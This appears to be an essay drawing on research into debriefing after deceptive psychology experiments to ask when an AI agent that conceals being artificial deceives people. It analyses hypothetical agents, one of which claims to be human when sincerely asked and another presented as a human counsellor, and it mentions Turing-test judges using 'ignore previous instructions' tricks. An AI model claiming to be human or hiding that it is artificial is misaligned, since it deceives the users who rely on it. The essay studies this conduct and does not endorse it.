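# When Concealing That an Agent Is Artificial Becomes Deception: Evidence from Debriefing Research

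## Deceived research subjects and undisclosed AI agents

Deception in psychological research means misleading participants about some aspect of a study, such as its purpose or the identity of the other people involved. Social psychologists adopted it widely in the 1960s and still use it. Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments*, a review of the arguments for the practice, reports that deception peaked in one leading journal in 1978, when 73% of articles involved it. In the 1990s the figure was still between a third and two-fifths. After a study, experimenters normally debrief their subjects, telling them what was hidden and why. Some researchers have also measured how subjects reacted to the news and whether they trusted the next experimenter. This work provides several decades of evidence on how people react when they find out that they were wrong about their situation.

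An undisclosed agent is an AI system that interacts with people who haven't been told it is artificial. It can put them in a similar position, since they may think it is human and may or may not find out later. The psychologists' subjects are a useful comparison because the experimenters misled them on purpose, recorded exactly how, and usually told them afterward.

### Why experimenters deceive

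Hertwig and Ortmann describe two standard reasons for deceiving research subjects. Some situations worth studying seldom arise on their own, so experimenters have to stage them. People also change some behaviour when they know that someone is watching for it. For example, subjects who knew that a study was about giving in to pressure would probably take care not to give in. Both reasons applied to the best-known case, Stanley Milgram's experiment at Yale on how far ordinary people will go in hurting a stranger because an authority tells them to.

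For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from New Haven and the surrounding towns, who thought they had signed up for a study of memory and learning. Each man and a supposed second volunteer drew slips of paper from a hat to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips read "Teacher", and the second volunteer was a 47-year-old accountant whom Milgram had trained to play the learner. The experimenter, played by a high school biology teacher, had the learner strapped into a chair in the next room and seated the subject at a shock generator with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. For every wrong answer, the subject had to go one switch higher. The generator was fake, but each subject first got a real 45-volt shock from it to convince him it worked. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. If a subject balked, the experimenter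 worked through four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Twenty-six of the 40 subjects continued to 450 volts. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered. Fourteen laughed or smiled nervously, and one man had a fit so violent that the session had to stop.

Milgram gave 14 Yale seniors a detailed description of his obedience experiment, and on average they predicted that 1.2% of people would go to the end of the shock series. The actual figure was 65%. That gap is a good argument for staging the experiment, since asking people gives a badly wrong answer, but it doesn't prove that every part of the deception was necessary. Milgram himself seems to have wondered whether it was. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) reprints an undated note from the archive in which he imagined paying a fully informed volunteer, say, $100 to risk real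 shocks, and guessed that the results would hardly change. With that design, nobody would have had to pretend to be the learner, but the volunteer would have been hurt.

### Baumrind, Milgram and Kelman

The year after the study appeared, the psychologist Diana Baumrind criticized it in *Some thoughts on ethics of research* (1964). She argued that subjects have a right to expect some concern for their welfare from the psychologist running the experiment. She thought the procedures likely to do the most long-term harm were those that made people lose their dignity, self-esteem or trust in rational authority. Some of these harms can occur without stress, since a subject could stay calm and still come away trusting authority less.

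In a reply the same year, Milgram said that he had not expected such extreme tension and that Baumrind had confused this unforeseen outcome with the procedure itself. According to Macmillan's *The Aftereffects of Milgram's Study*, he asked who would have objected if everyone had stopped at "slight shock". He could also point to a follow-up survey in which most subjects said they were glad to have taken part.

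The claim of surprise now looks weak. Russell quotes Milgram's research proposal of January 1961, written before the official experiments began, which predicted "extreme tension" in some subjects. The question about "slight shock" is stronger, since fewer people would probably have complained if every subject had stopped at the first switch. But those subjects would still have held false beliefs about the draw, the learner and the purpose of the evening, so the question does not answer Baumrind's point about trust. *Baumrind’s Reflections on Her Landmark Ethical Analysis of Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (2013) reports that she essentially reaffirmed her objections some fifty years later, including her objection to deceiving subjects while they were giving their consent.

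In *Human Use of Human Subjects* (1967), the social psychologist Herbert Kelman wrote that deception had become an almost standard feature of social psychological experiments. He accepted that there were good reasons for it in many experiments, and that psychologists probably could not study many significant problems without it. But he worried that potential subjects would grow steadily more distrustful, so that "the more research we do, the more difficult and questionable it becomes." Part of his fear was spillover, in which one deception changes how people later treat others who never deceived them. An honest experimenter would then face suspicion, meaning subjects' belief that the researcher may be deceiving them.

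### What happens in a debriefing

The dispute helped bring in written rules. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* (Um, 2024) sets out the American Psychological Association's rules. Psychologists may deceive subjects only if the study's value justifies it, no honest method would work as well, and they do not expect the deception to cause physical pain or severe distress. They must also explain the deception, preferably as soon as the subject has finished, and allow subjects to withdraw their data.

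Under Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure*, the experimenter first gently asks what, if anything, the subject suspected. Asking this first makes sense because it is hard for people to say what they had guessed once they know the answer. The experimenter then gradually reveals the deception and explains what the study was really about.

Um, following the ethicists Sommers and Miller, lists four aims of debriefing. The first is dehoaxing, or correcting the false beliefs that the study created. Lancaster University defines it as convincing participants that they have been deceived, and "convincing" seems the right word, since people who have just been deceived by an experimenter have some reason to doubt what they are told next. The second is desensitising, or relieving the distress that the study caused. Milgram, for instance, arranged a friendly reconciliation between each subject and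 the unharmed accountant. Third, the experimenter has to justify the deception, so that the subject can hold somebody to account for it. *Debriefing and accountability in deceptive research* (2008) goes further and argues that subjects are owed an apology. Fourth, the offer to withdraw data restores a little of the choice that the deception took away.

Radford University adds the aim of repairing trust between researchers and participants in general, which addresses Kelman's worry. That is a lot to ask of one conversation, and Mills (1976), in *A Procedure for Explaining Experiments Involving Deception*, warned that debriefing can itself do harm unless the experimenter takes great care.

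In a recent study, *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*, subjects made risky choices with money that they believed would go to other people, one of them a stranger. Afterwards, the experimenters told them that the stranger did not exist and that the subjects themselves would get the money. They explained why they had used deception, reminded subjects of their right to withdraw their data, and took questions. Then they asked who had noticed the deception. Of 38 subjects, 32 said they had been entirely unaware and five had been suspicious but unsure. Those five often said they had doubted that the stranger was real but had not noticed the deception about the money. Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they answered after being told the truth.

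Milgram's debriefing was less complete than his paper suggested. Because the paper has a passage headed "Interview and dehoax", scholars assumed for years that he had told his subjects the shocks were fake. The Open University still teaches that he revealed the study's true purpose at once. Russell, drawing on archival research by Perry, reports that Milgram did not tell subjects the shocks were fake in the first 18 of the experiment's 24 versions. Some 600 subjects left believing that they had given real shocks. The staff apparently told them that the labels on the machine were for mice and small rats, so the learner had suffered less than it seemed. Milgram feared that word would get around New Haven and leave him without suitable subjects. He tried to desensitise the 600 without dehoaxing them, and this failed for at least one man, who later searched the newspaper obituaries to see whether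 he had helped to kill the learner.

### False purposes and false roles

A debriefing has to correct the specific false beliefs a subject holds. Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed all 117 studies that the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* published in 2002 and found deception in 63. Those studies usually combined two or three kinds of deception, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Method | What the subject is wrong about | Share of the 63 studies |
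|---|---|---|
| False purpose | What the study is mainly about | 87% |
| Bogus device | The materials, such as an invented sign-up sheet | 62% |
| False feedback about oneself | Information about the subject | 30% |
| Role deception | The identity of the people they interact with | 24% |
| False feedback about others | Information about another person | 24% |
| Two related studies | Whether the two have anything to do with each other | 9.5% |
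| Unaware of measure | Whether the study has started, or is recording them | 3% |
| Unaware of participation | Whether they are in a study at all | 0% |

Two kinds of deception matter most here. False-purpose deception misinforms subjects about what a study is for, and is often mild. In *Deception in psychological research*, Kimmel (2011) defends deception as a last resort. He gives the example of telling people that they are in a learning experiment when the researcher means to test their memory, and compares most of today's research deceptions to white lies. Role deception misinforms subjects about who or what they are interacting with. Milgram used both kinds when he falsely told subjects that the study was about learning and that the learner was another volunteer.

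Role deception is the closest precedent for an undisclosed agent because both can leave people mistaken about who or what they are dealing with. Someone who writes to a shop about a missing parcel knows what the conversation is for, but may wrongly believe that a person is answering.

Sometimes the match is closer, because the false person is also software. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, an experiment on ostracism, subjects believed they were tossing a ball on a screen with other participants. The other players were actually a computer script, which in one condition threw them the ball twice at the start and never again. They then read in a debriefing that there had been no other participants and that the two universities in the cover story did not exist. All of them confirmed that they fully understood the others were a computer, but this is weak evidence of what they believed,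 because nobody could continue without confirming it.

The precedent is limited because the ball-tossing subjects knew they were in a study, a local ethics committee had agreed to the debriefing, and subjects were routinely told the truth at the end. Someone who uses a shop's chat window has not volunteered for a study, and will learn that the agent was artificial only by accident or if the operator chooses to tell them. People may also forgive deception by a scientist more readily than deception by a company.

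### Four agents

Undisclosed agents conceal what they are in quite different ways, and it helps to have four imagined ones to hand.

Agent A answers questions about parcels and refunds in the chat window of an online shop. Its answers are correct, and it says nothing about what it is. It has no name or face. Customers who think a person is typing rely on a default assumption, which people hold until they learn otherwise.

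Agent B gives the same answers, but its operator has added a human name, a photograph and delays that imitate typing. Agent B never states anything false about itself. Still, someone chose the photograph, and the delays seem to have no purpose except to suggest that a person is typing.

Agent C says that it is human when a customer sincerely asks. A customer who has asked the agent to play a character, and is still continuing the role-play, is not asking sincerely.

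Agent D gives emotional support that its operator presents as coming from a person. Someone who writes to it about a divorce might value the replies partly because they think a person took the trouble to write them, and that supposed person may be a large part of what they came for. Agent A's customer, by contrast, wants a refund and gets the same refund whoever sends it.

Agents C and D clearly fit the definition of role deception. Agent B fits if a photograph can count as misinformation. Agent A is harder to classify because nobody has given its customers any false information.

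For each of the four agents, we should also ask whether concealing that it is artificial wrongs the people it deals with, as well as whether it deceives them. Kelman (1982), in *Ethical Issues in Different Social Science Methods*, treats withholding relevant information as a violation of informed consent even when nobody has misrepresented anything, so subjects can have a legitimate complaint without active deception. Um argues that deception need not be dishonest, as when it is the only way to save an innocent life. Measuring harm can't settle either question, because both authors hold that one can wrong people without doing them any measurable harm. Agent D might wrong users who all feel better for having written to it, and Agent A might deceive customers who wouldn't mind.

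## How silence about being artificial produces a false belief

Agent A's operator has told customers nothing false, and many researchers would say that it therefore hasn't deceived them. Hertwig and Ortmann looked at how other reviewers had counted deception in journals and found that all of them counted lies. Some reviewers counted any "explicit misstatement of fact", and others counted any information that "actively misled subjects".

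There was nearly as much agreement that experimenters may withhold some information. On the usual view, an experimenter who doesn't reveal the hypothesis, or what happens to subjects in the other conditions, has not deceived anyone. The economist Hey distinguished not telling subjects things from "telling them the wrong things", and called only the second deception. Even Baumrind accepted in 1985 that a researcher can disclose less than everything without intending to deceive.

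The agreement does not extend to cases where researchers leave a participant's default assumption uncorrected. People who arrive at a laboratory usually assume that the study starts when the experimenter says so. If the experimenter has been recording them since they walked in, they are wrong about their situation even though nobody has lied to them. Some reviewers counted such cases as deception and others left them out. Hertwig and Ortmann, who place Gross and Fleming on both sides, suggest that the reviewers may have disagreed about whether these cases were deceptive, or may just have found them too hard to count. They are harder to count than false statements because reviewers have to guess at expectations that no one wrote down.

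A customer's belief that a person is typing is also a default assumption, so the consensus doesn't cover Agent A. Experimental economics has a strong norm against deception, and a survey of economists included a closer case. In *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021) asked nearly 700 researchers to rate seven borderline practices from 1 (not deceptive at all) to 7. The researchers gave the highest score, 5.33, to using actors or computers that follow a script without telling the subjects. Next, at 4.78, was saying "random" and relying on subjects to mistake 75% odds for even ones. The other five scored between 3.2 and 3.9.

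Economists who mostly tolerate omissions therefore seem to make an exception when the omission concerns who the other party is. The evidence is imperfect because the scenario groups actors with computers, and because subjects in an economics laboratory have more reason than a shop's customers to expect candour. Charness and colleagues also surveyed 445 students who had signed up for such experiments. The students rated the deceptiveness of the same practice at only 4.20, although their version added that participants are led to believe they face another participant like themselves. They thought it more deceptive not to tell people that they are in an experiment at all, rating this 4.53, while the researchers rated it 3.23.

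### Lying, deceiving and keeping quiet

Philosophers have worked out finer distinctions than the experimenters needed. James Edwin Mahon sets them out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement that you believe to be false to another person, with the intention that they believe it. Lying therefore needs a statement, and there are no lies of omission. Agents A and B do not lie, but Agent C does. (Whether software can have beliefs or intentions is a hard question, but it needn't hold things up here, since the operator who set Agent C up to say it is human certainly has them.)

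According to the philosopher Thomas Carson, a liar also guarantees the truth of what she says, and so invites trust and betrays it. This helps explain the exception for role-play. A customer who has asked Agent C to play a ship's captain doesn't think the agent is guaranteeing the truth of "I was born in Bristol."

A person can deceive without making a statement, for example by wearing a wedding ring when she is unmarried or a police uniform when she is not a police officer. Agent B's photograph and typing delays work the same way. Unlike lying, deceiving someone requires that she come to hold a false belief. If a customer asks Agent C whether it is human and doesn't believe its "yes", Agent C has lied to her without deceiving her.

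Beyond this the definitions differ, as the case of Agent A shows. Mahon's own definition requires the deceiver to bring about evidence on which the other person bases the false belief. Agent A's operator has planted no such evidence. Fluent, correct answers are arguably evidence of a person, and were very good evidence until a few years ago, but the operator would want correct answers even if every customer knew that Agent A was artificial.

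In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted far more as deception. They held that people can deceive by omission, by letting someone acquire or keep a false belief. An adult who doesn't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus is deceiving the child in this sense. They also held that deception can be unintentional, so by their account Agent A deceives any customer who takes it for a person, even if its operator never considered the matter.

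A middle version still counts omissions, but only intentional ones. Whether an operator is deceiving customers then depends on facts about the operator that customers can't see. Suppose an operator tried a line reading "You are chatting with an automated assistant", noticed that more customers left, and removed it. That operator is intentionally letting customers go on believing something false. An operator who installed the same software and never wondered what customers would think isn't doing so intentionally. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, similarly counts deliberate withholding as deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. He adds that a deliberate deceiver must want the person to draw that conclusion.

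The table applies these definitions to the four agents, assuming in each case that the customer does come to believe a person is there.

| What deception requires | Agent A (silent) | Agent B (photo, delays) | Agent C (says it is human) | Agent D (support "from a person") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit misstatement | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence brought about to mislead (Mahon) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
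| Intentionally causing or allowing a false belief | Depends on the operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causing or allowing a false belief, intended or not (Chisholm and Feehan) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Agent B is less puzzling than it first seemed, because it counts as non-deceptive only if deception requires an explicit false statement. By that standard, the man in the police uniform isn't deceiving anyone either.

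Withholding a fact also differs from concealing it. Agent A's operator withholds what the agent is by not volunteering it, while Agent B's operator conceals it by doing something that makes the truth harder to find. Concealment usually looks worse, but it isn't always deception. Mahon considers someone who hides part of a newspaper so that another person won't read about a distant earthquake. Mahon argues that this merely keeps her ignorant of the earthquake, without giving her a false belief about it. In the same way, Mahon distinguishes not knowing the capital of Estonia from thinking that it is Riga.

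A customer who assumes Agent A is a human employee has a false belief. If she never wondered who was typing, she may only be ignorant, and on Mahon's view nobody has deceived her. We need evidence about what people assume to know which case is more common.

### What people assume when nobody mentions AI

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 people in the United States to imagine receiving an email and to judge its sender. They told one group that the sender had written the email, a second that AI had generated it, and a third that either was possible. They said nothing about AI to a fourth group. People told that AI had generated the email thought much worse of the sender. The fourth group's impressions were virtually the same as those of people told that the sender had written it, even though 46% of the whole sample said they had used AI to write messages in the previous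 two weeks.

Zhu and Molnar attribute the false belief to people not thinking of the possibility that AI was involved. They compare their email experiment with an earlier study by Molnar and colleagues, from May 2021, in which people judged how risky it was for somebody to dine indoors. People who had heard nothing about the diner's vaccination status rated the risk as low as people who knew the diner was vaccinated. Once the researchers prompted them to think about vaccination, they became much more critical. In the email experiment, by contrast, even people who heard that AI might be involved formed overly positive impressions.

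The fourth group may never have thought "a person wrote this", so some of them were perhaps ignorant rather than mistaken. But they judged the sender as they would have if they had believed it, which for most practical purposes amounts to a false belief. The evidence applies imperfectly to Agent A, because the emails were hypothetical and came from human senders who might have had help, while people who open a shop's chat window may already partly expect software.

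### What silence tells a customer who does think about it

Suppose a customer does wonder whether she has reached an AI, and knows how common undisclosed agents are. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that half of all chat partners are AI, and that a share *d* of the AI partners disclose it. Human staff say nothing either way. Out of 200 chats, 100 are with people and 100 with AI. If *d* is 0.8, then 80 of the AI partners disclose and 20 stay silent. A customer whose partner has said nothing is in one of 120 silent chats, of which 20 are with AI, so the chance that she is talking to an AI is 20 in 120, or 17%. In general,

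P(AI, given silence) = ½(1 − *d*) / [½(1 − *d*) + ½] = (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

| Share of AI partners that disclose | Chance that a silent partner is AI | Silent AI chats out of every 100 AI chats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100 |
| 50% | 33% | 50 |
| 80% | 17% | 20 |
| 95% | 5% | 5 |

Suppose a customer starts out 50% sure that her partner is human. If no AI partner discloses, she learns nothing from silence and should stay at 50%. If 95% disclose, she should be about 95% sure that a silent partner is human. Her reasoning is sound, but if her partner is one of the 5% of AI partners that don't disclose, she is confidently wrong. The more other agents disclose, the more a silent one misleads, even though its own behaviour hasn't changed.

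The figures in the last column also fall, so this is not an argument against disclosure. With 95% disclosure, each person who meets a silent AI is further from the truth, but far fewer people meet one. The result also depends on how common AI is. If nine in ten chat partners were AI and 95% of those disclosed it, a silent partner would still be AI 31% of the time, so a sensible customer would keep some doubt.

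If nearly every AI agent disclosed that it was artificial, and especially if the law required it, customers could reasonably read silence as "I am a person". Mahon's encyclopedia article allows that a person can lie by staying silent where silence has an agreed meaning, and cites *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case. A prospective juror had not raised his hand in response to questions, and the court treated this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. The comparison is not exact, because the juror had been asked a question.

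Research on labels has found a similar effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that people find unlabelled items more credible when only some of the items around them carry a warning. This "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) warns that AI labels could work the same way, since readers may assume that an unlabelled text is human-written and trust it more, even when it is inaccurate. The implied truth effect concerns warnings on disputed content rather than chat partners, so it supports the direction of the calculation but none of its numbers.

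### Whether people can find out for themselves

Silence would matter less if customers could easily tell whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge exchange text messages for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then say which was the person. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, judges picked it over the actual person 73% of the time. Without that persona, judges picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

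Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another test with 205 new participants and a fixed 15 minutes per game. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, Meta's LLaMa 3.1 56% of the time, and ELIZA 17% of the time. The LLaMa result was not reliably different from guessing. Judges who often used chatbots, or knew more about how they work, were no more accurate than the rest.

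These judges had a much better chance of spotting an AI than a shop's customer would, because they knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI, could compare the two side by side, and had no other task. Their most common approach was still small talk. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried tricks such as telling the partner to ignore its previous instructions, though Jones and Bergen can't say whether the tricks worked or whether better judges happened to use them. Few people asking about a refund would try either. In 19% of games the judge asked whether the partner was human, which could not help much because the AI systems had instructions to pass as people.

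The AI in the tests is more like Agents B and C than Agent A. The experimenters delayed its messages according to their length, much as Agent B's operator does. Agent A makes no effort to seem human, so a customer who was trying to spot it would presumably succeed more often than people did in the tests. If Agent A also answers truthfully when asked, its customer can easily find out by asking, but Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that it often wouldn't occur to her to ask.

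*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, helps to explain why people do badly. More than 3,800 people read pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, with one answer by a person and one by an AI. Some had to pick the AI's answer and others the person's. On the study's measure of sensitivity, where zero means guessing, people looking for the AI's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. Those looking for the person's answer scored 1.10 and 0.27.

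A simple statistical model could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 93% accuracy, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. When GPT-5 acted as the judge, it scored around 2 on the sensitivity measure. Zhao and colleagues conclude that much of the failure comes from readers overlooking evidence in the text. Experience may help a little, since people who used chatbots more often were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, though not at identifying human ones. This differs from Jones and Bergen's finding, perhaps because comparing two finished texts is a different task from holding two conversations.

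Speech seems to be harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time overall, and 84% when the dialogue was between a human and a machine. Participants in *A moral Turing test* judged written justifications for moral and other choices, and they beat chance but were right less than 75% of the time. In a small experiment reported in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, and people still sometimes mistook models for humans.

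An operator therefore can't excuse silence by saying that customers can tell when an agent is artificial, because only some customers can, and only sometimes, mostly when an experimenter has told them to look.

### Asking people afterwards whether they were misled

Hertwig and Ortmann suggest a different way to handle default assumptions. Researchers normally define deception by what the experimenter did, but they could instead define it by whether subjects feel misled once fully debriefed. Hertwig and Ortmann knew of no attempt to put this into practice.

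The operator of Agent A could easily try this by picking a few hundred customers at random, telling them everything about the agent, and asking whether they felt misled. Nobody would have to argue about whether silence is an act or find out what the operator intended. The answer could also differ between a shop and a counselling service, as it probably should. But customers would disagree, and somebody would have to decide whether 10% or 50% of them feeling misled was enough to say that the agent deceives. Alternatively, one could say that the agent deceived some customers and not others, which is odd but perhaps correct.

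Hindsight bias makes the answers less reliable. People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it. A customer who had pictured an employee may say, after learning the truth, that she had known all along and that nobody misled her. The five suspicious subjects in the money experiment may have done something similar. Hindsight could also have the opposite effect, if a customer now remembers an innocent pause as a trick. One remedy is to ask people what they think they are talking to before telling them the truth. That gives much better evidence about their beliefs, but it returns to the old question of whether they had a false belief and leaves out how they feel about it.

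Whether people mind being misled matters less than whether they were misled, since a person can be misled and not care. A well-known review by Christensen (1988), quoted by Hertwig and Ortmann, concluded that research subjects "do not seem to mind being misled", which presupposes that they were misled. People do seem able to distinguish the two questions. The students whom Charness and colleagues surveyed rated undisclosed actors and computers 4.20 for deceptiveness, but only 2.94 for how negatively they would react to them. The survey would therefore have to ask separately whether people were misled and whether they mind. The answers will probably still influence each other, since someone who got her refund in two minutes may be less inclined to say she was misled.

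As AI agents spread, fewer customers will assume that a person is typing, and fewer will feel misled when they learn the truth. Under the debriefing-based definition, Agent A could therefore deceive people one year and not a few years later, even if its software stayed the same. This seems right for Agent A, because its silence no longer leaves customers with a false belief once they stop assuming that it is a person. Jones and Bergen likewise expect the results of Turing tests to change with people's expectations of machines. Those expectations have already shifted in some places. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon as a marketplace where readers can suspect any title of being AI-written and have no way to check.

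But the shift can go in either direction. More bots make people more suspicious of a silent partner, while more disclosure, as in the calculation above, makes them less suspicious. An uncomfortable implication is that if an industry concealed its agents for long enough, everyone would learn to expect them and would no longer be deceived. This would harm human staff too, because their customers would no longer believe they were human.

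The definition fails in clearer cases. Suppose Agent C tells a customer it is human, she believes it, and at the debriefing she says nobody really misled her. Agent C still deceived her, because it lied and she believed the lie. Or suppose a customer clicks past a plain notice that she is talking to software, and feels misled when she is reminded of it. Her feeling doesn't make the notice deceptive. Debriefed people's opinions are therefore better used as evidence about Agent A, where the other definitions disagree, than as a separate definition. That evidence would be much stronger if researchers had also asked the same people what they believed before they were told the agent was artificial.

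### Deceiving someone and wronging them

Mahon's article separates the question of what deception is from the question of whether it is wrong, and the wider definitions make this necessary. If adults deceive children whenever they leave their belief in Santa Claus uncorrected, then plenty of deception is harmless or even kind. Someone who accepts Chisholm and Feehan's definition can hold that Agent A deceives its customers without wronging them.

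Respondents to Charness and colleagues' survey made a similar distinction. They also rated how appropriate each practice would be if the question were important and there were no other good way to answer it. Students gave undisclosed actors and computers an average of 5.29 out of 7, so they thought the practice mostly acceptable under that condition, though fairly deceptive. Researchers found it less appropriate, with an average of 3.88.

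Kelman's complaint about withheld information can apply even when nobody holds a false belief. Suppose a customer sincerely asks Agent A whether it is human, and it replies only that it is happy to help with her order. She now suspects that it is software but can't be sure. She has no false belief, so on most of the definitions above nobody has deceived her. But she asked because the answer mattered to her, perhaps because she was about to explain that the parcel was for a funeral, and the operator has left her to decide what to say without knowing whether she is talking to a person.

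Whether a false belief wrongs someone depends a good deal on what she does because of it. Agent A's usual customer would have asked the same question even if she had known the agent was artificial, but someone who confides in Agent D might have written less or written to someone else.

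## What debriefed subjects say they feel

Since the 1960s, psychologists have told subjects that they were deceived and asked whether they minded. In the best-known surveys, most say they did not. The operator of an undisclosed agent could argue from this that a shop's customers have little reason to object to one, since even people who thought they were giving a stranger electric shocks said they were glad to have taken part.

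### The reassuring surveys

Milgram sent his former subjects a questionnaire on how they felt about the study. According to Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram*, 43% were very glad to have taken part, 40% were glad, and 1.3% were sorry or very sorry. Subjects who had obeyed to the end answered much like those who had refused. Many of them had sweated and trembled at the shock generator, so a milder deception might leave even fewer regrets.

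Surveys of students give even more favorable results. In *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research*, Smith and Richardson (1983) surveyed 464 undergraduates who had taken part in psychology experiments that term. Those who had been in a deception experiment rated the experience more positively than those who had not. This is probably because the experiments differed in other ways, not because students enjoyed being deceived. An experiment with a staged scene and actors is likely to be more fun than an hour of questionnaires. Hertwig and Ortmann mention other findings that fit this explanation, in which subjects of deception experiments said they were less bored and had learned more.

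Christensen reviewed the literature in 1988 and concluded that research participants do not perceive that they are harmed. In 1992 Sharpe, Adair and Roese found that the continued use of deception had not given subjects a worse opinion of psychological research. Kimmel reached much the same view as Christensen in 1998. By then defenders of deception could also point out that students were less critical of it than psychologists, faculty and members of ethics committees were.

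Hertwig and Ortmann noted that Christensen's review left out his own study from a decade earlier. It had concluded that people who knowingly take part in a manipulative experiment will try to resist manipulation in later ones. This doesn't strictly contradict the review, since a person can bear no grudge and still be on guard the next time, but the phrase "do not seem to mind" doesn't capture that wariness.

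### Subjects who did mind

Other studies found a good deal of annoyance. In an experiment by Allen (1983), only the subjects who had been deceived during the session rated the experiment as worthless, were annoyed with it and would not recommend it to a friend. Cook and colleagues (1970) found that people who had previously taken part in deception studies thought experiments less scientific and less valuable, and cared less about following the instructions. Epstein and colleagues (1973) found that deception ranked second to danger among people's reasons for withdrawing from an experiment.

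Oliansky (1991) described a case of role deception in which subjects wrongly believed they had control over another participant, who was really working for the experimenter. This set off severe negative emotions in some of them. Of these studies, this one is the closest to the case of an undisclosed artificial agent.

Fisher and Fyrberg (1994) asked students how the participants in various published deception studies must have felt. Most thought the participants must have been embarrassed, sad or uncomfortable. These guesses are weaker evidence than participants' own reports, but the students had not been through the experiments and so had no reason to defend them. FORRT's *Participant partners*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Lasser and colleagues in 2020, with a mixed outcome.

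Finney's 1987 study is probably the most instructive. Finney repeated Solomon Asch's experiment in which subjects judge the lengths of lines after the rest of the group, all actors, have given an obviously wrong answer. The deceived subjects were more depressed, hostile and anxious than undeceived subjects. But they did not avoid psychological research afterwards or doubt the study's scientific value. A researcher who had counted only how many subjects came back would have found no ill effect. Hertwig and Ortmann cite Finney on both sides of the dispute, which seems fair.

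Companies mostly measure whether customers return. If customers keep shopping there after learning that Agent A is artificial, its operator may conclude that they don't mind, but some may feel as Finney's subjects did and still want to buy the shoes.

### What hurts about being deceived

Some of the disagreement arises because "deception" covers different experiences. Subjects may be upset because someone fooled them, or because of what they were fooled into believing. An experiment that Nicholas Epley and Chuck Huff published in 1998 helps to tell these apart, since it measured the effects of both deception and false negative feedback, meaning invented bad news about the subjects themselves. The negative feedback clearly caused distress, while the deception itself caused little.

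Epley and Huff also followed up with their subjects three months later, and those who had been deceived were still more suspicious. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008), a paper on deception in experimental economics, interprets the result as showing that deceived subjects expect to be more suspicious in future. A survey that measured only mood would have made this deception look nearly harmless and missed its lasting effect on trust.

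Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson (2013), in *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, compared how deceptive task instructions, false feedback and unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter affected subjects. The unprofessional behaviour damaged subjects' mood and their trust in psychological researchers, but the deceptive instructions and false feedback damaged neither. Boynton and colleagues conclude that ethics boards should reconsider the presumed risk of deceptive methods and pay more attention to how experimenters are trained and supervised.

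The two experiments had different results for false feedback, perhaps because the feedback itself differed, since being told you are a poor judge of people is different from being told you are a poor judge of dot patterns. In both, misleading instructions had little effect on mood. Deception about a study's purpose plausibly has little effect on mood too, and in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* it made no difference to how honestly people behaved. A subject who learns that a learning study was a memory study has lost very little. By contrast, an experimenter's rudeness is unpleasant at the time and remains so after the debriefing.

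The deceptive instructions in Boynton and colleagues' experiment did not hide who or what the subject was dealing with, so the result doesn't automatically apply to an agent that conceals that it is artificial. An operator could still fairly conclude that a courteous undisclosed agent will leave customers in a better mood than an ill-tempered employee would.

### When the truth is a relief

In many of the best-known deception experiments, subjects get good news at the debriefing. Milgram's subjects learned that the learner was unharmed. Others learned that their bad score was invented, that nobody had really left them out of the ball-tossing game, or that they could keep the money they had been given. Because these subjects find out at the same time that they were fooled and that things are better than they thought, a question about how they feel now picks up their reactions to both.

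Learning that an agent was artificial is seldom good news. For Agent A's customer it is roughly neutral. Agent D's user learns that no person ever read what she wrote about her divorce, so she loses something that had comforted her. The laboratory equivalent would be to tell subjects they had done brilliantly, let them enjoy it for some weeks, and then explain that everyone got the same message. The surveys therefore probably understate how people would react to the truth about Agent D.

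Milgram's survey is the clearest example of the problem, because he had let most of his subjects go home believing the shocks were real. Griggs and Whitehead (2015), in *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments*, draw on four years of work by the writer Gina Perry, who listened to 140 recordings of the sessions and interviewed former subjects. Most subjects learned the full story only in July 1962, nearly a year later, when Milgram sent them a report on the study and a questionnaire.

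According to Discover, the report went out after only a few weeks. Griggs and Whitehead's account is more credible because it rests on the subjects' own questionnaire answers and on transcripts of group interviews that a psychiatrist held with some of them. In *When subjects become objects*, Baumrind (2015) discusses Perry's evidence that Milgram misled his colleagues as well as his subjects.

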